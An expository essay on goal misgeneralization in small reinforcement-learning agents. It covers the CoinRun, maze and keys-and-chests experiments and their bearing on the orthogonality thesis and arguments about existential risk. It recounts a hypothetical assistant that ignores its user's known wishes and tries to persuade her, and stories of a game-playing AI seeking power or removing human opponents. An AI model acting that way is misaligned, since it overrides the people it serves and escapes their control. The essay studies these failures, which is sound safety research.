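# Whether goal misgeneralization in small reinforcement-learning agents bears on general intelligence

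## The question and the argument behind it

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural-network agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, as competently as before. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, and they disagree about whether finding it in a game-playing network is evidence about much more capable and general AI systems.

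Some recent work treats it as such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain how general-purpose AI models could become misaligned, meaning that they acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing artificial general intelligence, counts studies of goal misgeneralization as the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge in a system spontaneously. One reason to doubt these uses is that a generally intelligent system might be able to question whether it is pursuing the right goal, which a network that plays one game cannot do. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raised an objection of this form against the best-known argument that AI threatens human survival. Their objection does not mention CoinRun, but critics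 can use it to discount the experiment.

### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns a task by trying things, without its designer specifying how to do the task. A program called a reward function returns a number for what the agent did, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions leading to higher numbers become more likely. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes in the image on the screen and outputs a move. The reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

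*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search through possible policies for one that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, so the quantity to maximize is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The paper also notes that most state-of-the-art AI systems use reinforcement learning somewhere in their training, which is one reason people concerned with large systems are interested in small agents.

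The reward is closer to a filter on behavior than to an instruction that the agent reads and obeys. The CoinRun network receives the screen as input, but not the rule that assigns 10 points to the coin. Once training stops, the reward no longer alters the network, which keeps whatever policy happened to score well.

More than one policy can score well in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on a later test. Training performance gives no reason to prefer either. Which one emerges depends on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. "Go to the coin" and "go to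 the right-hand end" are two such solutions, since they earn the same reward in the original training levels.

The two diverge only out of distribution, that is, in situations that differ systematically from those in training. The game generates its levels automatically, so a new level can have unfamiliar obstacles and still be of the kind the agent trained on, as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. A level with the coin halfway along is out of distribution.

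### Failures of skill, target and reward

Capability misgeneralization occurs when an agent does badly out of distribution because it has lost its competence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place near the top of the map. Langosco and colleagues regard this as the less worrying failure, because an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident, whereas an agent that keeps its competence can use it to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

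In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call what the designers rewarded the "intended objective" and the goal the trained agent appears to pursue its "behavioral objective." In CoinRun, the intended objective is reaching the coin and the behavioral objective is moving right. Moving right is a proxy that coincides with the intended objective in training but may not do so later. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Under their definition, an agent that could not reach the relocated coin even after a little further tuning would show a failure of capability. Both groups identify the goal from behavior, and Shah and colleagues state that a network can meet their definition without representing a goal or desiring it.

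Reward misspecification, which discussions of AI risk often mention alongside goal misgeneralization, is a different fault in which the reward itself fails to capture what the designers want. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), gives the example of a system that was meant to win a boat race. Its designers rewarded it for in-game points, and it learned to steer in circles that kept collecting them. The boat earned a high reward for behavior that nobody wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent earns a low reward when the coin moves. A better reward function would have helped with the boat but not in CoinRun, where the reward was already correct and the training levels failed to distinguish the rewarded goal from its proxy.

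### The orthogonality thesis

The wider argument about existential risk is older than these experiments and does not depend on them. One of its premises is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as means. Bostrom writes that one could conceive of an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximize the number of paperclips in its future.

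Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He deliberately leaves out richer notions of rationality on which some goals would be irrational in themselves. He argues that even if there were moral facts that moved every fully rational agent to act on them, a system might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. He allows that a very simple system may be unable to hold very complex motivations, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

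Later writers have shifted the claim towards systems that people might build. *General purpose intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, and that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the modest claim that training a system to reason very well about means does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

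*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis's separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This does not seem to answer Bostrom, because his claim is about which agents are possible, while the history of organisms concerns how some actual agents arose. It is a stronger objection to using the thesis to make predictions about the systems people will build.

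### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that these readings use the word "intelligence" in different senses. In the premise about control, superintelligence means something that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, which is general intelligence like the human kind but greater. In the premise about goals, the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" has Bostrom's narrower sense of finding good means to a given end, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. An argument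 whose central term changes its meaning between premises is invalid. They add that the argument isn't saved by the fact that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a generally intelligent system.

The obvious repair is to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments. Humans can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and give them up as a result. A person raised to pursue the goal of counting sand grains could come to question it. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an intellect that surpasses the human one in virtually every domain could not do the same.

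Suppose instead that both premises concern instrumental intelligence. Systems with superhuman instrumental intelligence already exist, such as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, and they threaten nobody. A chess program optimizes its play and has no information about anything beyond the board. In stories where such a program becomes dangerous, it works out that it would win more games with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity or no human opponents. To work this out, it must step outside the frame of the game and consider its wider situation. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between frames as a feature of general intelligence. Their example is an adult who lets a young child win at chess after realizing that the point of playing is for both to enjoy it. They ask why a system that can consider its own power supply would not also consider whether winning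 is worth pursuing.

Philosophers and AI researchers dispute both halves of the dilemma. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Bales and colleagues point out that many people in history have combined general intelligence with dangerous goals. Müller and Cannon claim less than some summaries suggest. They allow that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, possibly catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

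### What trained agents add

Unlike sand-counters and paperclip maximizers, which are hypothetical, the CoinRun agent exists, and it combines real skill with a target that it never examines. Müller and Cannon describe a standard model of AI in which designers give an optimizing machine an objective, and the objective stays fixed however good the machine becomes at reaching it. CoinRun differs from this model because the designers supplied a correct reward but got an agent with a different target. The experiment therefore bears on where unintended goals might come from, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open.

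A critic can accept all this and still be unconvinced. Müller and Cannon's classification would put the CoinRun agent with AlphaZero, as instrumentally intelligent in a very narrow domain, and they already grant that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization rely crucially on very simple systems. Researchers still study such systems. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small maze agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, citing the many-stage training of frontier AI systems as a reason to learn how early goals shape later ones. They chose a toy setting because it let them vary the training history in a controlled way. They aim to understand how training forms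 a target, which can be worth knowing whether or not a more intelligent system would later reconsider that target.

The two sides often argue about different claims. One is that a trained system can skillfully pursue an unintended goal. Another is that training is likely to produce such a system. The strongest is that a system would still pursue an unintended goal even if it were generally intelligent.

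A single clear case is enough to establish the possibility, if it makes sense to say the network has a target. Such a case goes somewhat beyond Bostrom's thesis, which is about logical possibility, because it shows that an ordinary training method with a correct reward can produce the combination.

It is harder to tell from the same examples how likely goal misgeneralization is. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in the CoinRun test levels specifically to look for the failure, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples, which they designed to display it, reveal little about how often it happens in practice. Langosco and colleagues offer a general argument instead of a measured frequency. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to build robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the intended objective in training but diverges from it afterwards.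 They expect almost every real-world problem to meet both conditions, but they describe the conditions as necessary and by no means sufficient. Thorstad, also without a measurement, expects the range of misgeneralization to narrow as systems become more capable and train on a wider variety of situations.

Müller and Cannon's objection concerns whether the combination survives general intelligence. The dispute is over the effect of being able to reflect on goals, so the CoinRun result cannot test it directly, because the CoinRun network lacks that ability. Repeating the experiment with more networks of the same kind would not change this. The result could still matter indirectly, because if training can instill a proxy before a system is able to reflect, any later reflection starts from that proxy.

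### Mistaken by whose standard

The idea that a general intelligence would "notice" its mistaken goal involves two steps. The system has to detect that its goal differs from the intended one, and then revise the goal as a result. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that does the first without the second. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learns to arrange social events for its user, Alice. Because she usually meets her friends in restaurants, it acquires the goal of booking restaurants. When the pandemic arrives, it knows that Alice would now prefer video calls, but it books restaurants anyway and tries to persuade her to go. The example is invented and is no evidence that real assistants would behave like this, but it shows that detection without revision is a coherent possibility. An argument that a general intelligence would understand what its designers meant is therefore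 only part of an argument that it would comply.

Calling a goal "mistaken" also requires a standard. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, and in levels with plenty of keys it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. If it pursued keys only as a means to opening chests, collecting the surplus was a mistake by its own standard, and more instrumental intelligence, in the form of better planning, would be enough to correct it. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their instrumental goals routinely as they learn more. If keys had become a final goal, however, the behavior was a mistake only by the designers' standard, and better planning would only make the agent collect keys more efficiently. To correct this kind of error, the agent would need some reason to give weight to a standard other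 than its own.

Müller and Cannon answer that ethical reflection could supply the reason. But what is ethical can differ from what the designers intended. There is no ethical reason to prefer touching a coin to reaching the right-hand end of a level. If a CoinRun player somehow became able to reflect, it might well conclude that running to the right was pointless, but it would still have no reason to go back for the coin unless it also cared what its designers had wanted. The difference could be more serious when the stakes are higher. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept them.

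## The CoinRun, maze and keys-and-chests experiments

CoinRun is one of four experiments in which Langosco and colleagues set out to produce goal misgeneralization. Two of the four put into practice ideas that Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019 without training any agents. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed training an agent on mazes with a marker at the exit and then moving the marker. Barnett proposed a maze containing keys and chests, and predicted that an agent trained where keys were scarce would learn to collect as many of them as possible.

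jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, announced the results in a forum post that accompanied the first preprint. They used an earlier name for the phenomenon, "objective robustness failure", and hoped that their examples would draw researchers' attention to it as the boat race had done for reward misspecification. The revised paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, where Langosco and colleagues described the experiments as the first explicit empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The claim is about deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network with many layers.

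### The games and the agents

All four experiments use modified games from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to measure how well agents generalize (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program generates practically unlimited levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few of them. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent at the first several, but a test on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Even when the training levels came in random order, agents needed as many as 10,000 of them to play new levels about as well as familiar ones.

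Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels. They needed this variety for the agents to keep their skill when the environment changed, but they also wanted to show that it isn't enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Procgen varies the layout, obstacles and artwork, but an agent can see 100,000 layouts without ever seeing a coin anywhere but the right-hand end.

At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image and chooses one of 15 actions. Its network is feedforward, so nothing carries over from one image to the next. Langosco and colleagues started from a standard design and removed its memory component. This matters little in ordinary Procgen games, which Cobbe and colleagues designed to need little or no memory. They found that networks with and without memory score about the same.

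Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can shift the policy. Training lasted 200 million steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the agent, without further training, on altered levels it had never encountered.

### CoinRun

A CoinRun level is a long side-view landscape. The player starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. In training, the coin stood next to a wall at the far right, and touching the coin ended the attempt. In one test, Langosco and colleagues changed only the coin's position, moving it to a random spot that the agent could reach, and the agent generally ran past it.

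The agent still often touches the coin in these tests, because a randomly placed coin is frequently in its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily arise because the trained agent is better at staying alive.

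Individual levels are more revealing than these averages. In one, the standard agent passed the coin and reached the far wall, where it kept jumping up and down with the coin visible behind it. Attempts last up to 1,000 steps, so the agent had time to go back. It could also have reached the coin, since another agent, trained with a proprietary method, went back and collected it in the same situation. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting that method, which their company had developed, so they had some interest in the standard agent doing badly.

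Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a different training algorithm and a network that could carry information from one image to the next. They averaged their results over ten training runs. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's score hardly changed, though it should have dropped considerably if the agent had been steering towards the coin. The replication also shows that the failure doesn't depend on the network being unable to remember earlier images.

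Langosco and colleagues' own comparison is slightly less clear. They worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have influenced the agent's movements, but only slightly. Jacob Hilton, one of the designers of Procgen, commented on jbkjr and Langosco's post that the agent was without doubt best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

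Cobbe and colleagues found that a network trained with its view of the screen blanked out still averages about 5 points out of 10 in ordinary CoinRun, so an agent can score fairly well by running blindly to the right. The agent trained with the screen visible does much better, reliably reaching the coin in ordinary levels, and it keeps its ability to avoid obstacles when the coin is moved. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a real loss of skill in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

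"Reach the right-hand end", "keep moving right" and "go to the tall wall" all describe the agent's behavior in the basic test equally well. Langosco and colleagues say that, for their purposes, it is enough that some plausible proxy explains the behavior. But they also ran further tests to separate these candidates, which bear on whether the agent has a goal at all.

### Cheese in the corner

In Procgen's maze game, the player is a mouse that earns a reward by reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a modified version in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the ordinary game. The agent went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

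The maze experiment shows competence better than CoinRun does. A CoinRun level runs in one direction, so a strong habit of moving right gets an agent a long way. In a maze, the route to the upper right corner may first lead down or to the left, and the agent has to find it in a layout it has never seen. An agent that could only move up and right would soon get stuck at a wall.

In Hubinger's proposal, the exit was the intended target and the marker was the proxy, so an agent that followed the marker to its new position would have failed. Langosco and colleagues reversed this, making the object the intended target and its location the proxy. The same movement through a maze can therefore count as success or failure depending on what the designers intended, and in mazes where the object and location always go together, the agent cannot find out which one they intended.

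Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this last point into a definition. Let V(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect in a given level if reward follows the true goal, and let Ṽ(π) be the same quantity if reward follows the proxy. The level is non-distinguishing if

argmax Ṽ(π) ⊆ argmax V(π),

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner meets this condition, because the shortest route to the corner is the shortest route to the cheese. Training on such levels can never count against an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. When the cheese is somewhere else, the condition usually fails.

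Abdel Sadek and colleagues also rebuilt the experiment from scratch, putting the cheese in the top left corner and giving the agent a grid of symbols instead of a picture. Agents trained with PPO on non-distinguishing levels again failed to go for the cheese when it was placed elsewhere. This makes it unlikely that the original result came from a peculiarity of Procgen's graphics. However, their network was of the same general type and also had no memory.

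### The yellow line

In the other maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line that appeared at a random spot in each maze. At test they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match the training object in color or shape but not both. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went to the yellow gem. It did so 89% of the time (n=102), excluding cases where it could reach the gem only by passing through the red line.

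The test levels do not contain the original target, whereas in CoinRun the coin was only moved. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. If the designers had meant it to collect yellow things, the same 89% would be a success. Training gave no reason to favor either goal, so even a much more intelligent player would have had to guess or ask.

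The result also has a technical weakness, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek found when they tried to reproduce it (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The game draws its mazes at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a large maze, each square ends up only two or three pixels wide, and thin objects can vanish. The line disappeared in about half of the levels they sampled, and the gem in about a fifth. So in many trials the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible.

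Ramanauskas and Şimşek then removed this problem by using a 5-by-5 maze and redrawing the objects in pure colors. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several were just as capable and had no preference.

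When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents went for the line instead of the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek argue that most of this effect is still due to color rather than shape. The agent receives its picture as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will also find a green line there, but it will barely detect a red one. Which grid an agent relies on seems to depend on chance during training. Against a black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). The rest remains partly unexplained, and one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something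 about shape.

In newer work, Brown and Young trained agents to reach a single object in 8-by-8 mazes, using three colors and four shapes, and then offered them pairs of objects. Shape tended to guide their agents' choices more strongly than color, so the 89% is not evidence of a general preference for color in networks of this kind.

Across these studies, the agents' choices are usually orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a numerical score, fitted the scores to some of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

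### Keys and chests

For the fourth experiment, Langosco and colleagues adapted the Procgen game Heist into the maze that Barnett had proposed. The agent picks up a key by reaching it and opens a chest by reaching it while holding at least one key. Each chest uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

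The agent's habit of collecting every key before opening the last chest served it well in training and badly in the test. An example with illustrative numbers shows why it worked in training. Suppose a level has 3 keys and 6 chests, and each chest is worth 1. The agent can open only 3 chests, so it can earn at most 3, and only if it collects every key. Because keys limit the score, an agent that always heads for another key, and opens chests as it comes across them, will do nearly as well as one that plans its route around the chests.

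Now suppose that a test level has 6 keys and 3 chests. The most that the agent can earn is still 3, but three of the keys are surplus. Say that it has opened two chests and holds a key for the last one, but spends 30 steps gathering the surplus keys before going there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last chest is then worth

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

of what it would have been worth if the agent had gone straight to it. The detour has thrown away about a quarter of that chest's value and gained nothing in return.

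Langosco and colleagues actually used a discount factor of 0.999, at which the same 30 steps reduce the value only to about 0.97. Hoarding keys therefore loses the agent little training reward as long as it eventually opens the chest. But the agent's average reward was much lower in the many-keys levels than in the many-chests levels. Delay alone wouldn't explain a large drop, so unless the test levels also had fewer rewards available, the agent must have been leaving chests unopened.

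The keys-and-chests game displays the player's collected keys at the top right of the screen, and the agent sees this display as part of its input image. Occasionally the agent tried to reach these keys, which it already had, and spent the rest of the attempt doing so while chests remained shut. It would seldom have had several spare keys in training, because there was nearly always another chest to spend them on, so a full inventory was probably unfamiliar.

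In CoinRun, the proxy and the intended objective coincide perfectly during training, and neither is a means to the other. In keys-and-chests, a key is useful only because it opens a chest, and training partly distinguishes collecting keys from opening chests. An agent that collected every key but never opened a chest would earn no reward in any level, so training could not have produced an agent that ignored chests entirely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who also rebuilt this game, accordingly describe levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as only approximately non-distinguishing. Their agents misgeneralized in the same way when given levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

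Discounting may explain how an agent comes to pursue a means as if it were an end. If a key typically leads to an open chest k steps later, picking it up is worth about γᵏ times the value of the chest. In training this holds for nearly every key, because there is always a chest for it. A network can therefore score well by treating keys as valuable without checking whether any chests are left. The check is needed only in the test levels, where a surplus key is worth nothing. Langosco and colleagues suggest a related reason, that keys are a more frequent target than opened chests.

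It is less clear that the agent pursued keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, the researcher Adam Shimi suggested that the objective might instead be to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". In that case, keys are still a means of opening chests, and the agent is following a plan that no longer suits the situation. Shimi asked whether the agent goes on to open the chests when it doesn't get stuck on its inventory. Checking this would help begin to distinguish the two interpretations.

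The episodes with the inventory don't fit either description well, since chasing keys it already holds would neither gain the agent more keys nor help it open chests. The behavior looks more like that of a policy that moves towards anything resembling a key. These episodes are closer to a failure of capability than to the skillful pursuit of a wrong target. The detours for real keys remain a fair example of goal misgeneralization, since the agent has to find its way through an unfamiliar maze to make them.

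### What the agents had to go on

The experiments show that a correct reward can still produce a skilled agent that pursues the wrong target. Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior was consistent over several random seeds, and other researchers have reproduced it in each of the games, subject to the reservations about color and shape.

But the agents had almost no means of discovering that their target was wrong. A human player who reached the far wall in CoinRun after passing the coin would probably turn back, because every earlier level had ended at this point and this one hasn't, which suggests that something is missing. The player may also know from other games that coins are usually there to be collected. The agent has no record of earlier levels to compare with this one, only their effect on its network's parameters. Shah and colleagues' version has a memory component that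 can carry information through a single attempt, but it was trained only on levels that ended at the coin, so it had no chance to learn what it might mean for a level to continue.

The agent also has no language, so nobody can tell it that the coin is what counts, and it has learned nothing about coins beyond what they look like in this game. Missing the coin has no effect on it, because the score is not part of its input and training has stopped. If the agent kept training in the altered levels, the rewards there would adjust its policy, which is why experiments that mix such levels into training have such different results.

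In CoinRun and the cheese maze, training did not provide the information needed to identify the intended goal, and more intelligence would not have made up for that. A perfect reasoner given every CoinRun training level and a complete list of the rewards could work out that the coin and the end of the level always went together, and that it did not know which of them mattered, but it could not work out that the coin was the goal. The agent's failure to identify the coin as the goal is therefore no sign of a general obstacle to noticing a mistaken goal.

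In the keys-and-chests experiment, unlike the other two, the intended objective could be inferred from the training record, because the agent was rewarded for opening chests and never for picking up keys. A system that could review its past rewards would have had enough information to conclude that surplus keys were worthless. But the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained could see only the current image of the maze.

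## Whether these agents have goals at all

An agent can find its goal mistaken only if it has a goal. A thermostat behaves as if it aimed at a temperature, but nobody expects it to reconsider that aim. How relevant small agents are to the dispute depends partly on whether they literally pursue the wrong goal or only behave as if they do. Some researchers have tried to settle this question by defining goals in terms of behavior, and others by examining the trained networks.

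### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues base their definition on a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The calculation formalizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain the same system either mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that some systems suit one explanation better. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because both descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo consists mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description, even though the network only reacts to the position on the board.

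Orseau and colleagues call a system a "device" when they describe it by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when they describe it by what it optimizes. To choose between the descriptions, an observer records a trajectory τ, the sequence of what the system observed and did, and works out how probable it would be under each:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

In the first line, R is a possible reward function, p(τ | R) is the probability that something trying to maximize R would produce the trajectory τ, and η(R) is how plausible R seemed beforehand. The terms in the second line have the same meanings, with a fixed policy d in place of R. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

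Real agents make mistakes, so the calculation assumes that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. It then averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and each step is the single best move towards a certain square. If that square is the goal, the path's probability is the average of (1 − ε)²⁰, which is 1/21. If there are 300 equally plausible goal squares, p_agt is at least 1/6,300. Choosing among four directions at random would produce the same path with probability of about one in a trillion. A simple reactive rule can do much better than chance, but it does not easily match a path that turns wherever the goal requires.

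Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under a model of an agent pursuing a reward function (p_agt) than under a model of a device that maps inputs to outputs (p_dev). An observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward function best explains the behavior.

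They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of trajectory. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
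| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, which represents goal misgeneralization, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the trajectory is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable if something was optimizing a reward. In the third row, which represents a failure of capability, the device description scores better by 3, which favors it by about 20 to 1 on these rounded figures. But neither description explains the wandering well. Fifty random choices among four directions would score 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69, so the device description does no better than assuming random movement.

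The check shows that the calculation can separate the two failures when they are clear-cut, but not that a trained network has a goal, because Langosco and colleagues generated these trajectories from simple rules. They specified that the misgeneralizing "policy" should take the shortest path to the old position. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose. For CoinRun, the mazes and keys-and-chests, they inferred the goals by watching the agents and running further tests.

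The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers. In the grid experiment, a device's only input was the kind of square in front of it, which makes purposeful travel hard to imitate. At the other extreme, Orseau and colleagues consider all computable devices. One of these is a program containing a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never lengthens the description by more than a fixed amount. They accept this relativity and call their definition relative in their paper's subtitle.

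One of the paper's examples suggests how the calculation might turn out for CoinRun. A triangle moves along the walls of a room, and the calculation strongly favors describing it as a device rather than as an agent that wants to avoid walls (20.09 against 45.55), because "when there is a wall in front, turn right" accounts for everything it does. A sceptic could similarly describe the CoinRun agent as following the rule "go right, and jump when something is in the way." But the rule would have to cover the timing of jumps over chasms, saws and moving enemies, and the more detail it needs, the better "it is trying to get as far right as possible" looks by comparison. The agent that heads for the corner of an unfamiliar maze is a stronger case for having a goal, since no short list of reactions would get it there.

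### Definitions that ask about capability and intention

Shah and colleagues count a behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well without further training, a test that doesn't involve comparing probabilities. Several goals may fit the same behavior, and the network need not represent any of them. A system is capable of a task if it could learn to perform the task well with little tuning, relative to learning from scratch. Goal misgeneralization requires that the system be capable of the intended task and that its behavior in the new setting be consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one. For their own examples, they also wanted a non-trivial task on which the system scored close to the maximum, which prevents an observer from inventing a goal to fit every behavior.

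Neither definition explains why an agent acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. People who water their plants intend them to grow, because they would stop watering if the plants were certain to grow anyway. The test can be applied to the published CoinRun results by looking at what an agent does when the coin is directly in front of it. The standard agent keeps heading for the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

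This is more informative than saying that the standard agent got the wrong result, because it also applies to training levels, where the agent reached the coin every time without intending to. But Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes their full definition requires, so they conclude only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason. They also warn that their behavioral test would attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. The intentions it attributes match a system's own reasons only if the system adapts optimally to changes in its environment, which a small game-playing network does only roughly, if at all.

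### Different targets within one agent

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a method that produces a network with two outputs. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Both use the same image-processing layers. If the network contains anything like a representation of what is worth reaching, the critic is an obvious place to look.

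Langosco and colleagues ran the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had therefore learned a proxy too. When the researchers traced which parts of the image affected its output, the wall at the end had at least as much effect as the coin.

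They then let the player walk through the end wall. An agent whose target was the wall should have stopped there, or gone back after passing through. This agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical attempt, the critic's estimate peaked at about the 35th step, when the player was just to the left of the wall, but the actor carried on. The actor's target was something like "keep moving right," while the critic's was something like "be at the wall." By Ward and colleagues' reasoning, the agent did not intend to reach the wall either, since getting there did not change what it did.

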